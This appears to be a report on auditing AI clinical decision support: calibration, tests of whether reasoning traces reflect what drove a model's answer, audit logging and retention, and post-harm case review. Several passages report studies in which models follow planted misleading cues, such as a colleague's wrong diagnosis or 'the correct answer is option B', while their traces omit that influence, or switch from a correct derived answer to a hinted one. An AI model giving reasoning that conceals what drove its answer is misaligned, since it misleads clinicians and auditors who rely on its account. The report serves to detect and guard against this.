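Probabilities are calibrated if answers given a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. TypeSafe trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess calibration, and that a hospital would have to check it and set its own thresholds on its own patients.

Other studies suggest that the check is essential. Madrid-García and colleagues found that when Jev gave an answer a score of at least 0.90, it was right 98.5% of the time on rheumatology exam questions but only 84.6% of the time on the harder patient descriptions, though the second figure is based on only 13 answers. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a separate open model with a similar design. It ranked patients' risk of dying in hospital very well, but its probabilities were off by an average of 0.286. A recalibration method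 that needs only 50 to 200 local cases with known outcomes cut the error to 0.007. Until a hospital has recalibrated its model, a reviewer should put more weight on a large jump between two steps than on the exact figure at either step.

The thresholds are also medical judgements. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) includes an emergency triage task in which the penalty for missing an emergency is ten times that for a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, admitting the patient has the lower expected penalty once 10*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens at 1/11, or about 0.09. Decision2Care's threshold for ordering a laboratory test is 0.5. Because the question is whether the patient should have the test, Jev's score may already account for the harm of missing a disease, but nobody has shown that it does. The threshold is at least explicit, so it can be challenged.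 A hospital could lower it for one test and rerun last year's cases to see which missed diagnoses would have been caught and how many more tests the laboratory would have done.

Scored choices probably suit narrow questions best. Across 32 tasks, Yang and colleagues found that scored-choice models were 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate than text-writing models from the same families, but the text-writing models took 11 to 76 times as long. On tasks that required clinical judgement, the gap for two of the models widened to 11 and 15 points. In one triage task, nurses chose the right level of urgency 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the best scored-choice model.

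A hospital can use both a scored-choice model and one that writes out its reasoning. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes a calibrated scored-choice model as a natural first stage, with a more expensive model handling the difficult inputs. If Decision2Care passed the half of its cases it was less confident about to MIRA-v2, the average wait would be roughly half of MIRA-v2's, and the harder cases would come with written reasoning as well as scores. The reviewer would then have to check whether that reasoning produced the answer.

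## Testing whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

A language model can write a fluent, medically correct reasoning trace that had little to do with its answer. Each token of the answer depends on all the preceding text, including the patient's notes, so the notes can influence the answer without going through the trace. For example, if a referral letter contains the words "probably a pulmonary embolism", the model might settle on embolism because of the letter and still write a trace about breathlessness and a swollen leg. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this, because developers often reward a model for correct answers but not for accurately describing how it reached them.

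Reading a trace more carefully won't show whether the stated reasoning drove the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning didn't cause it, so a test of faithfulness has to change something and run the model again. Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care this way by removing test results. To test written traces, researchers plant a misleading cue, edit the trace, or change one fact about the patient.

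### Sound reasoning and right answers

A trace can also be unsound, which is a separate fault from being unfaithful. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 58-year-old man who has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Doctors use a points score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc to help decide whether such a patient needs a drug to prevent clots. He gets one point for high blood pressure and one for diabetes, and his total of 2 means he should have the drug.

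Two traces both arrive at 2. One checks all eight scoring rules against the notes. The other makes four errors:

- it confuses his age with his weight and his creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function;
- it skips the rule for ages 65 to 74;
- it infers high blood pressure from his creatinine, although the notes state it outright;
- it merges the rules for vascular disease and sex.

These errors happen to do no harm for this patient. If the faulty reasoning drove the answer, then with a normal creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL instead of 1.4, the model would have missed his high blood pressure and given a score of 1. But the model may have worked out the score correctly from the notes and written a bad account of it, in which case it would still give 2. A reviewer can find the four errors by reading the trace, but has to rerun the case with the lower creatinine to learn whether they are dangerous.

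*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) measures soundness on a larger scale. Physicians wrote its 1,536 test items and linked each medical claim in the marking criteria to a passage in a source. Ten models answered at least 97.5% of the guideline questions correctly. When they were given a real laboratory report and had to notice the clinical problem themselves, they earned only 18% to 45% of the available points. On these reports they averaged 0.77 for identifying the relevant information, but 0.17 for matching it to evidence and 0.16 for their recommendations.

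The evidence score is low partly because a response had to name a supporting source, and a model that has learned a rule may not cite a source for it. When Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for more detail, the longer responses also scored higher, so a system that writes briefly to save time may score lower than its reasoning deserves. The benchmark grades what a response contains and doesn't test whether the stated reasoning produced the recommendation.

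A reviewer may not know the right answer either. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had one model, without access to the correct answer, check whether another's steps supported its conclusion. On mathematics problems with a misleading hint, some models derived the right answer in the trace and then replaced it with the hinted one. Clinical traces are worth checking for the same kind of replacement. The choice of checker matters, since GPT-5.2 detected deference to users in Claude 3.5 Sonnet that GPT-4o had missed.

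### Planting a misleading cue

Suppose a hospital runs 200 past cases through the model twice, once unchanged and once with an added line saying that a colleague favours a wrong diagnosis. The model switches to that diagnosis in 40 cases, and in 10 of those the trace mentions the colleague's opinion as a reason. The disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 160 cases don't count because the model didn't switch to the colleague's diagnosis.

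When the colleague's opinion swayed this model's answer, the trace omitted that influence three times in four. A trace that shows no improper influence is therefore poor evidence that there was none. This doesn't mean that 75% of the model's everyday traces are false, because a trace can omit one influence and include others accurately, and the omission rate may differ for other kinds of cue. The 10 traces that included the colleague's opinion may also be inaccurate in other respects.

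The figure is also imprecise: with only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 40%. Some switches may be due to chance, since models don't always repeat their answers. If rerunning the unchanged cases produced the same wrong diagnosis in 10 of the 200, the colleague's opinion would account for only about 30 of the 40 switches, and the disclosure rate could be as high as 33%.

A hospital should also look at how often the cue changes the model's answer. This model switched its answer without mentioning the cue in 30 of 200 cases. A model that switched in 100 cases and mentioned the cue in 50 of them would have twice the disclosure rate but would make 50 undisclosed errors.

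The test became well known through *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that traces often left out cues that had changed the answer, such as a set of worked examples whose correct answers all had the same letter. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The rate at which models disclosed the cues was often below 20%, according to Linzmayer and Elhadad's *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026). Rewarding correct answers in training improved faithfulness at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

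Tests on medical questions have since found that models are easy to sway. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions with a hint naming a wrong option. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The study examined explanations the models wrote on request, which may differ from their hidden reasoning traces. A hint such as "The correct answer is option B" is also close to an instruction, so a model might be more sceptical of a doubtful line in a patient's notes.

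Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two subtler cues on 8,627 medical questions. One was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. They then checked, for 1,153 of the questions, whether the model's visible answer mentioned the cue.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: invented claim | Chose the wrong option: bare assertion | Answer silent: invented claim | Answer silent: bare assertion |
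|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion swayed every model more often, and the answers mentioned it less often. In the two models whose full traces the researchers could read, the traces mentioned the cue 81% to 98% of the time, much more often than the answers did. These rates include cases where the cue didn't change the model's answer, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's figure or with the 25% in the example above.

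A bare assertion moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. A wrong diagnosis that staff have copied from note to note may therefore be more dangerous than a patient's mistaken guess, and a hospital should plant both kinds of error in its test cases.

### Editing the trace

If a reasoning trace drives the answer, damaging the trace should change the answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models with four sets of medical questions. The researchers cut traces short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted an irrelevant sentence, and then had the model continue from the damaged version. The median change in accuracy was about zero. But the question was still intact, so a model could ignore the damage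 and solve it again. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong.

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, July 2026) used a more targeted edit and got a different result. It tested two medical models that read both images and text, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 questions each about X-rays and other scans. The main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that had fixed answers, nearly all of them yes or no. A separate language model changed one clinical detail in each reasoning trace, such as the side of the body or whether an abnormality was present, and identified the answer the edited trace implied. The researchers then checked whether the audited model gave that answer.

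They inserted each edited trace in two ways. One version presented it in the prompt as outside evidence. The other put it where the model's own reasoning would normally go, so the model only had to write the answer.

| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Placed as its own reasoning, edits to left or right only | 17.2% | 47.4% |

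Rewording a trace without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content of the edit. They responded least when the edit swapped left and right, which is worrying because confusing the two can lead to surgery on the wrong part of the body. That result is based on only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

How a reviewer inserts edited text can reverse the test's conclusion about a model. Labelling the text "your own earlier finding" made LLaVA-Med less likely to follow it (16.0%). Telling a model what it "previously found" does not reproduce the original run. To insert text as the model's own reasoning, a reviewer generally needs an open-weight model that she can run herself.

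The audit shows that a trace can drive these models' answers, but not that it did in the original run, when the image and the unedited trace may have supported the same answer. The traces were also very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and no radiologist checked the edits. Xu and colleagues' models had more opportunity to recover, because most of the edits didn't imply a different answer and the models could continue reasoning. Long traces in current models could behave like those in either study.

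A cue can influence a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model had adopted the cue's wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace off at various points and attached the first part to the same question with the cue removed. With invented claims, the wrong answer typically became as likely as not about a third of the way through the trace, compared with nearly three-quarters of the way through with bare assertions. A reviewer might therefore find where the reasoning went wrong without learning that a cue had influenced it.

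### Changing one clinical fact

A hospital can also change the patient's notes instead of the trace and run the model again. If the changed fact matters, both the trace and the answer should change. Xu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still discussed acute mountain sickness in its new trace and gave the same answer.

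They made similar changes to severity, age, sex and the presence of symptoms for the 11 models whose traces they could read. The average results were as follows, with two of the four figures worked out by subtraction:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace did not mention the new fact | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Trace mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as their main evidence that traces are "decorative", meaning that they don't drive the answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the changed questions and found that answer still defensible in 98.5%. A trace can also reasonably omit a new age that makes no difference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that "decorative" is a milder criticism than "unfaithful", which would mean that the trace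 misdescribes what drove the answer.

The 16.6% should worry a reviewer more. In those cases the change altered the answer, but the trace didn't mention the new fact. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always picked the most probable token. The clinicians examined 75 changed answers and both judged 10 of them harmful, including one that reclassified signs resembling sepsis as non-urgent after a change to the patient's age or sex. Most of the models were small and are now old, so a hospital shouldn't apply these percentages to a current product.

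Afolabi and colleagues removed facts instead of changing them. Each model quoted the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, and the researchers blanked out those words one step at a time. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. The quoted facts may not have been the real reasons, but several findings often point to the same diagnosis, and a doctor wouldn't abandon a diagnosis of pneumonia because one of them was missing. The researchers also report that a larger share of wrong answers became right than right answers became wrong, but there were few wrong answers to begin with, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

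The test works best with facts that ought to change the advice. When a hospital replays the amoxicillin alert without the allergy, it should check both the alert's colour and the new trace. If the trace now gives the tenfold dose as the reason, it has changed in line with the notes. If it still cites the deleted allergy, nobody should rely on the trace to explain the original alert.

### What an imperfect trace is still good for

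Zaman and Srivastava (2025) criticize these tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no written account can include everything that influenced a calculation spread across billions of numbers. They planted cues in general-knowledge and reasoning questions and found that at least 80% of the affected traces didn't mention the cues. They then applied other tests to the traces that omitted the cues, such as replacing the trace with an ellipsis or making the model unlearn individual steps. For some models, more than half of those traces passed one of these other tests.

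They also sampled many traces for the same question. With a cue attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly helped with less obvious cues. This measure is generous, because if each trace independently has a 25% chance of mentioning a cue, at least one of 16 will mention it 99% of the time. A hospital usually has only the trace from the original run, but a reviewer who can still run the same model could generate more and look for influences the saved trace left out.

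The best evidence that imperfect traces are useful comes from Linzmayer and Elhadad. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to flag answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected answers. It caught 46% of the influenced answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, and 78% when it was also given guidance on what to look for. The best result from reading only a visible answer was 32%. The researchers developed the guidance from the same cases they tested it on, so 78% is probably an overestimate, but reading the traces worked better even without the guidance.

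*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that traces alone don't suffice as explanations but accepts that they are useful for communication and monitoring. If a trace mentions a colleague's opinion, for example, the hospital has good reason to rerun the case without that opinion. The colleague may still have influenced the answer even if the trace mentions only the patient's symptoms.

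### Whether shorter traces are less faithful

Shortening traces often makes them less faithful, but the loss depends on the method and on what the reviewer wants to learn. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small reasoning models to write less, using three methods and 15 settings in all. They measured faithfulness by how much a trace helped other models predict the reasoning model's answer about a similar person:

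gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is the proportional reduction in prediction errors when the trace is provided. If the predictions are 70% accurate without the trace and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Traces from models not trained for brevity gave gains of 30% to 38% across seven tasks, three of them medical. Training for brevity significantly reduced the gain in 11 of the 15 settings. In one of the other four, traces became 65% shorter and the gain rose slightly.

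Most of the loss came from less consistent answers rather than missing text. Before the training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose. The traces still presented slightly raised glucose as the main risk factor, but they had become a poor guide to the model's answers. A hospital could detect this inconsistency by running the same patients through the model several times, without reading any traces.

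The influence of planted cues was usually still visible in shorter traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added lines such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" to 150 medical questions and used another model to check the traces for the cue's influence. Most settings lowered the detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, only slightly, but the shortest lowered it by more than 0.2 in all three models. The share of traces in which Qwen3-8B appeared to ignore the cue rose from 6% to 40%. In some shortened traces, the model instead gave a clinical argument for the wrong answer. In others, it mentioned the colleagues, but only as agreeing with a conclusion it seemed to have reached by itself.

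The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's usual traces than on their final length. A 500-token limit could therefore harm a model that normally writes 3,000 tokens but not one that normally writes 600. A hospital should run these tests on the version and reasoning setting it will use, and repeat them if the supplier makes the model faster.

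## What to record when advice is given

A hospital can run these tests on a real case only if it saved the right information when the software gave its advice. The audit log of an ordinary medical record system shows who opened or changed a chart but not what an AI model received or produced, so it isn't enough. Noori, Boussina and colleagues propose a fuller format called MedLog, with one record for each run of a model, in *A global log for medical AI* (2025). They tried it in hospitals in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States.

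### The minimum record

The table below draws on MedLog's fields and applies them to the amoxicillin warning.

| What to record | In the amoxicillin case | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | A number for this check, the patient and the clinician | Which other checks belong to the same visit? |
| Exact input | The full text sent to the model, including the allergy and the dose | Did the model have the fact it missed? |
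| Times | Request at 14:02:10, pop-up at 14:02:13, click at 14:02:15 | Did the advice arrive while the clinician could still act on it? |
| Model and prompt version | The dated release of the model and the numbered version of the prompt | Had anything changed since the system last worked properly? |
| Settings | Temperature 0.1, at most 1,024 output tokens | How much might the answer vary, and did the limit cut it off? |
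| Retrieved sources | The guideline passage the software looked up, with its date | Was the guidance out of date or wrong for this patient? |
| Output | Red, the rationale, the suggested action, and a probability if the model gives one | What did the model advise, and was it a close call? |
| Trace or summary | The text, or the supplier's encrypted version and a token count | Which possible influences should a replay test? |
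| Screen | The exact words of the pop-up, including "Dose not checked" | What could the clinician have known? |
| Response | Did not open "Why?", clicked "Change" | Did she see the advice, and what did she do about it? |

The recorded input has to be the text the model received, because the chart may contain more. Software often shortens or rearranges notes to fit them into a prompt. If the chart included a child's weight but the software left it out, the hospital needs to fix the software, and a better model wouldn't help.

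The log should also show how old each measurement was. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged a model that recalculated intensive care patients' risk of circulatory failure every five minutes. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the model's average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A clinician could easily have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement when the laboratory results were merely old. Tests before launch had found only a minor effect of this kind.

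The clinician's own computer should record what the pop-up shows at the moment it appears, because a server can record only that it sent the warning. When the infant died during Penda's rollout, Korom and colleagues knew what the model had advised but not whether anyone had seen it. Even a click is weak evidence that the clinician read the warning. The amoxicillin warning takes about three seconds to read, so a click after two seconds suggests that the clinician didn't finish it.

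MedLog lets a hospital save the detailed parts of a record, such as traces, only for a random sample of cases or for those that look risky. Random sampling is good enough for finding patterns, but a hospital that keeps 5% of traces has a 95% chance of lacking the one it needs when a patient is harmed. Keeping only the risky-looking cases would save the traces behind red alerts and discard those behind green ticks, including any where the system missed a dosing error.

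### Keeping the log off the critical path

The clinician doesn't have to wait for the record to be completed. In MedLog, the software builds it from several messages that share one number. It sends the first message when the model starts, with the input, the versions and the identifiers. Later messages add the output, the clinician's response and, if the hospital can link it, the patient's outcome. If the model fails or times out, the first message still shows that the check began.

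The software can save each message on the local machine and let a separate process send it to the main log. This method, called write-behind caching, also works in clinics with unreliable internet. Saving 50 kilobytes to a local disk usually takes a few thousandths of a second, compared with the half-second response time that CDS Hooks recommends. The software should save the opening message to disk before the model runs, because a crash would erase anything held only in memory.

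The right response to a log failure depends on the task. A penicillin warning should still appear, since the warning matters more than the record of it. If software changes blood-pressure doses without anyone's approval, it seems wiser to block the change until the system confirms that the log entry was saved, because the log will be the only account of that decision and the patient can wait a minute.

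Checking the reasoning in detail takes much longer than saving it. The TRUST framework by Huang and colleagues, the source of the earlier stroke-score example, breaks a trace into small parts that people or software can check separately. With a general-purpose model, this preparation can take 30 to 90 seconds for each of five steps. If the steps run one after another, preparation alone takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, while the clinician signing the amoxicillin order has five seconds.

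Huang and colleagues suggest giving a provisional answer and finishing the checks in the background, but only for lower-stakes uses. For medical diagnosis, they would hold the answer until the full check is finished. That could work for the blood-pressure adjustment, but an amoxicillin warning would be useless if it took several minutes to appear, so its checks have to run afterwards. The checks may become quicker, as Huang and colleagues expect smaller, specialised models to do the preparation much faster.

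A late check is useful only if somebody receives the result and can still reach the patient. It will also make mistakes; TRUST's audits were correct 72.4% of the time on 200 traces from general exam questions. If a late check flags the advice, a pharmacist has good reason to review the prescription, but the advice may still be right.

Each longer explanation that the software writes after the advice needs its own entry, with the time, the version of the model that wrote it and a label saying that it came later. Without the label, a reviewer might assume that the clinician saw the explanation at 14:02 when the software didn't write it until 14:09, or mistake it for the reasoning behind the advice.

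### What makes a replay possible

A replay requires the same model, and suppliers change their models often. Many suppliers offer both a general model name, which always leads to the newest version, and a dated name for a fixed release. Requesting the dated release is called pinning. The hospital should also log the version the supplier reports with each answer, in case it differs from the one requested.

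A hospital that pins a model release misses the supplier's improvements until it switches to a newer one, and it can use the pinned release only until the supplier retires it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep the weights itself. It needs one copy for each version it has used, along with the software that runs it. A model with 31 billion parameters takes about 62 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

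Prompts are easy to forget to record because staff can change them in minutes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends giving every prompt, search index and safety rule a version number and recording who changed it and when. It gives the example of a hospital whose note-writing assistant may have delayed follow-up on abnormal test results. The hospital's safety team would want to know whether somebody edited the prompt shortly before the delays began, and who approved the change.

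Even with everything pinned, the model may answer the same question differently each time. At the University of California San Diego's hospitals, Noori and colleagues logged a language model answering each question several times as it extracted facts for reports on sepsis care. On average, two answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant but 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis, the kind of question an incident is more likely to involve.

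Setting the temperature to zero doesn't completely stop the output from varying between runs. A supplier's server processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change how it rounds numbers. A single run therefore can't show whether the allergy affected the alert, so a reviewer should run the case many times with the allergy and many times without it. If the alert turns red in 18 of 20 runs with the allergy and 3 of 20 without it, the allergy clearly mattered.

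Corrections to the patient's chart can make a replay inaccurate without anyone noticing. Suppose a specialist rules out the child's penicillin allergy a month later and a nurse deletes the entry. If the log holds only a link to the chart, the replay will use the corrected version and the alert will not appear, so a reviewer may conclude that the model had invented the allergy. The Bern system used such links to avoid copying data. They are safe if the database keeps every earlier value and the link leads to the value the model used when it gave the advice. Otherwise the log needs its own copy of the text.

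### Showing that nobody has changed the log

After a patient comes to harm, both the hospital and the supplier may have a reason to alter the record. Ojewale and colleagues describe a cheap way to make changes detectable, called a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a piece of text. If anyone changes one character of the text, the code comes out completely different. In the chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

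*code<sub>n</sub>* = SHA-256(*entry<sub>n</sub>* + *code<sub>n−1</sub>*)

Each log entry has a code, calculated with SHA-256 from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. Suppose entry 500 records the clinician's click at 14:02:15 and someone changes it to 14:02:45. The code for entry 500 no longer matches its text. If the person recalculates that code, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A program that recalculates the whole chain can report the first entry that doesn't match.

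Someone who controls the entire log could still change an entry and recalculate every later code, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. For stronger protection, Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an outside time-stamping service. The hospital can regularly send it the latest code, which is only 64 characters long and doesn't reveal the notes. The hospital and the supplier could also exchange codes every hour, so that neither could rewrite the log alone. Digital signatures can prove which organisation wrote each entry.

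A hash chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. If the clinician's computer was running ten seconds fast, the chain would preserve the wrong time, and the error would be longer than the exchange, which took five seconds. Hospitals therefore need to synchronise the clocks on every machine that writes to the log. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events without proving that one caused another. A reviewer still needs a replay to establish cause.

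### Health-data and AI-logging standards

No finished standard yet specifies exactly what a hospital should log about AI advice. The closest health-data formats are two in FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging medical records. HL7 defines the first, AuditEvent, as a record of an event relevant to purposes such as operations, privacy and security. It suits entries such as "Dr Njoroge clicked 'Change' at 14:02:15". The second, Provenance, describes where a piece of data came from.

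HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development, uses Provenance entries to record AI involvement. An entry can include the AI system's version, the prompt, the patient data the system received, the time and the person who checked the result. But these entries are optional. The guide requires only a label showing that AI influenced the data, and the label doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed that data.

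The guide covers health data that AI produced or changed, so it can miss advice from decision support. If the clinician sees the amoxicillin warning and cancels the order, the chart may contain no new data to label. The same is true if she dismisses a correct warning and prescribes the drug herself. A hospital can still use the FHIR formats for its log, but it has to choose to record advice that changed nothing in the chart.

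HIPAA's security rule requires US hospitals to have audit controls but doesn't list the events to record. A log of who opened which chart can therefore satisfy the rule, even if it leaves out the advice the system gave.

ISO/IEC 24970 is the main general standard for AI logs. A draft of the European version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), makes risk the basis for choosing which events to log. Suppliers would have to justify their choice, explain how accurate their time stamps are and specify what happens when the log runs out of memory. The draft also notes that logging can slow an AI system down.

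*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, which is meant to connect it to the AI Act's logging duty, was still out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, still lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the Act, but that standard covers quality management.

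### How long to keep it

Storage space is rarely a good reason to delete these records. Suppose a hospital's software gives 1,000 items of advice a day and each record takes 50 kilobytes, enough for about 8,000 words. A year of records would take about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. At Mount Sinai in New York, a model that predicts missed appointments produced about 12,000 MedLog records a day, which at the same size would take a manageable 220 gigabytes a year. Scans are much larger, but the log can point to the copy in the hospital's image archive.

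HL7 warned in an earlier draft of its guide that recording the whole process produces very long records and may not be justified after a system's initial use. If a system calls many tools and other models, its records could be too long to read easily, so reviewers should have a good summary. The hospital can still keep the details.

The legal minimum periods for keeping logs are short compared with the time patients have to sue. The AI Act will require most logs to be kept for at least six months. HIPAA sets no specific period for activity logs, but hospitals must keep security documentation for six years, and some keep their logs for the same period. In England, an adult usually has three years from learning of an injury to sue, and a child usually has until the age of 21. The family of the four-year-old given amoxicillin could bring a claim 17 years later. Many US states allow two or three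 years, often with extensions for children and for injuries that patients discover late. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive generally ends a supplier's liability ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

Seventeen years of records would take about 310 gigabytes, which the hospital could easily store. The supplier will probably have retired the model long before the seventeen years are up. An old log would still show what the software advised and what the clinician did, even when nobody could replay the case.

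Privacy is the better argument for keeping less. A full log duplicates many patients' notes, often with weaker protection than the chart, and each extra year of records increases what a breach could expose. The log also shows how quickly each clinician clicked and how often they overrode the software, which a manager could use to discipline staff. Clinicians who expect that may start clicking "Change" to protect themselves. The GDPR lets a hospital keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose, and the possibility of a lawsuit is a weak purpose for keeping every detail about every patient for decades.

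Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging descriptive data, such as times and versions, in preference to raw text, and removing personal details where possible. For clinical advice, this goes too far if it means discarding the input. Without the patient's notes, nobody can replay the amoxicillin case or tell whether the model's input mentioned the allergy. A reviewer could use a hash of the notes to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to recover the notes themselves.

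A hospital can reduce the privacy risk without losing the ability to review a case:

- Keep the times, versions, output, screen text and clinician's response for as long as the medical record. They take up little space, and almost any review will need them.
- Store the input as links to fixed versions of the chart where the database allows it, so that the patient's notes exist only once.
- Delete long traces and later explanations sooner, perhaps after two or three years, unless someone has reported a problem.
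- Let only a few named people open individual records, and log each time they do.

The hospital must be able to delete a patient's notes without breaking the hash chain. Deleting notes stored in the chain itself would break it, so the hospital can keep the notes elsewhere and put only their hash in the chain. It should add a random value to the notes before hashing them, because otherwise someone could guess a short note and check the guess against the hash.

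When a patient complains or a clinician reports harm, the hospital should stop all deletion of records for that case the same day. It should also ask the supplier to keep the model release available and to preserve anything the supplier still holds, since the supplier's logs may last only 30 days.

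## Reviewing a case after harm

Once a hospital has stopped deleting the records of a case, it can begin to work out what went wrong. Most of the methods hospitals used for this long before AI still apply when software gave some of the advice.

### How hospitals investigate

In a root cause analysis, a small team gathers the records, interviews staff, builds a timeline and looks for the conditions that allowed the harm, such as an alarm nobody could hear or a ward short of nurses. In a morbidity and mortality conference, clinicians go through a death or complication together. According to Bao and colleagues, the clinicians ask what the team knew at each step and why it did or didn't order a test.

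Both methods depend heavily on judgement. NHS England's *Patient safety incident investigation* (2022) describes the analysis as "to some extent, subjective" and recommends that investigators use a consistent framework. One suggested framework, SEIPS, covers the people involved, their tasks, their tools, the organisation and the surroundings. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) uses SEIPS from planning to the final report, according to its publication *The investigator's toolkit*.

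Before a review can examine software's advice, someone has to notice that the software was involved. Patients and families often spot harm early, but they rarely know that a hospital used AI, and staff may not know either. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, warn that hospitals may therefore miss such events or blame the wrong cause. Economou, who leads AI governance at Duke Health, told Healthcare Innovation that there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to an event (*Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*).

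Duke has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone ticks it, a clinician who knows the AI tools and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review. They work with two people already accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. This seems better than a separate AI inquiry, which could easily overlook causes other than the tool, such as short staffing on the ward.

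Investigators can also replay what the software did, which they can never do with a person.

### Six steps in an invented case

In this invented case, a 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. A nurse takes blood at 21:05. At 21:40 a doctor saves her notes, and three seconds later the software displays: "Low risk of sepsis. Temperature only slightly raised, blood pressure normal." At 21:58 the laboratory reports a lactate of 4.6, more than twice the usual upper limit and a sign that his organs may be short of oxygen. Nobody acts on it until 00:50, when a nurse finds that his blood pressure has collapsed. He survives with permanent kidney damage.

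1. Preserve the record. Besides the audit log, the hospital saves the chart's edit history, the laboratory's time stamps and the staff rota. Investigators interview the doctor before showing her the log, because people easily adjust a memory to fit what they have just read.
2. Rebuild what the model received. The saved input contains no lactate, and no mention that the laboratory had a sample. Investigators have to use this text, because the chart now includes both the lactate and the diagnosis of sepsis.
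3. Replay the case unchanged. In 20 runs, the model answers "low risk" 17 times.
4. Change one input at a time. With the lactate added and everything else the same, it answers "low risk" twice in 20 runs.
5. Compare the replays with what the screen displayed and what staff did. The screen didn't mention a missing test. The software ran only when somebody saved a note, so it didn't run again at 21:58. The chart's access log shows that the doctor first opened the lactate result at 00:55.
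6. Assign causes among the data, the model, the interface, staffing and judgement.

| Possible cause | What the investigators found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The lactate arrived 18 minutes after the advice, and the input left out that it was pending | Contributed |
| Model | It still answered "low risk" in 2 of 20 runs with a high lactate | A separate fault that needs testing on other patients |
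| Interface | No warning about the pending test, and no new check when the result arrived | Contributed, and the easiest to fix |
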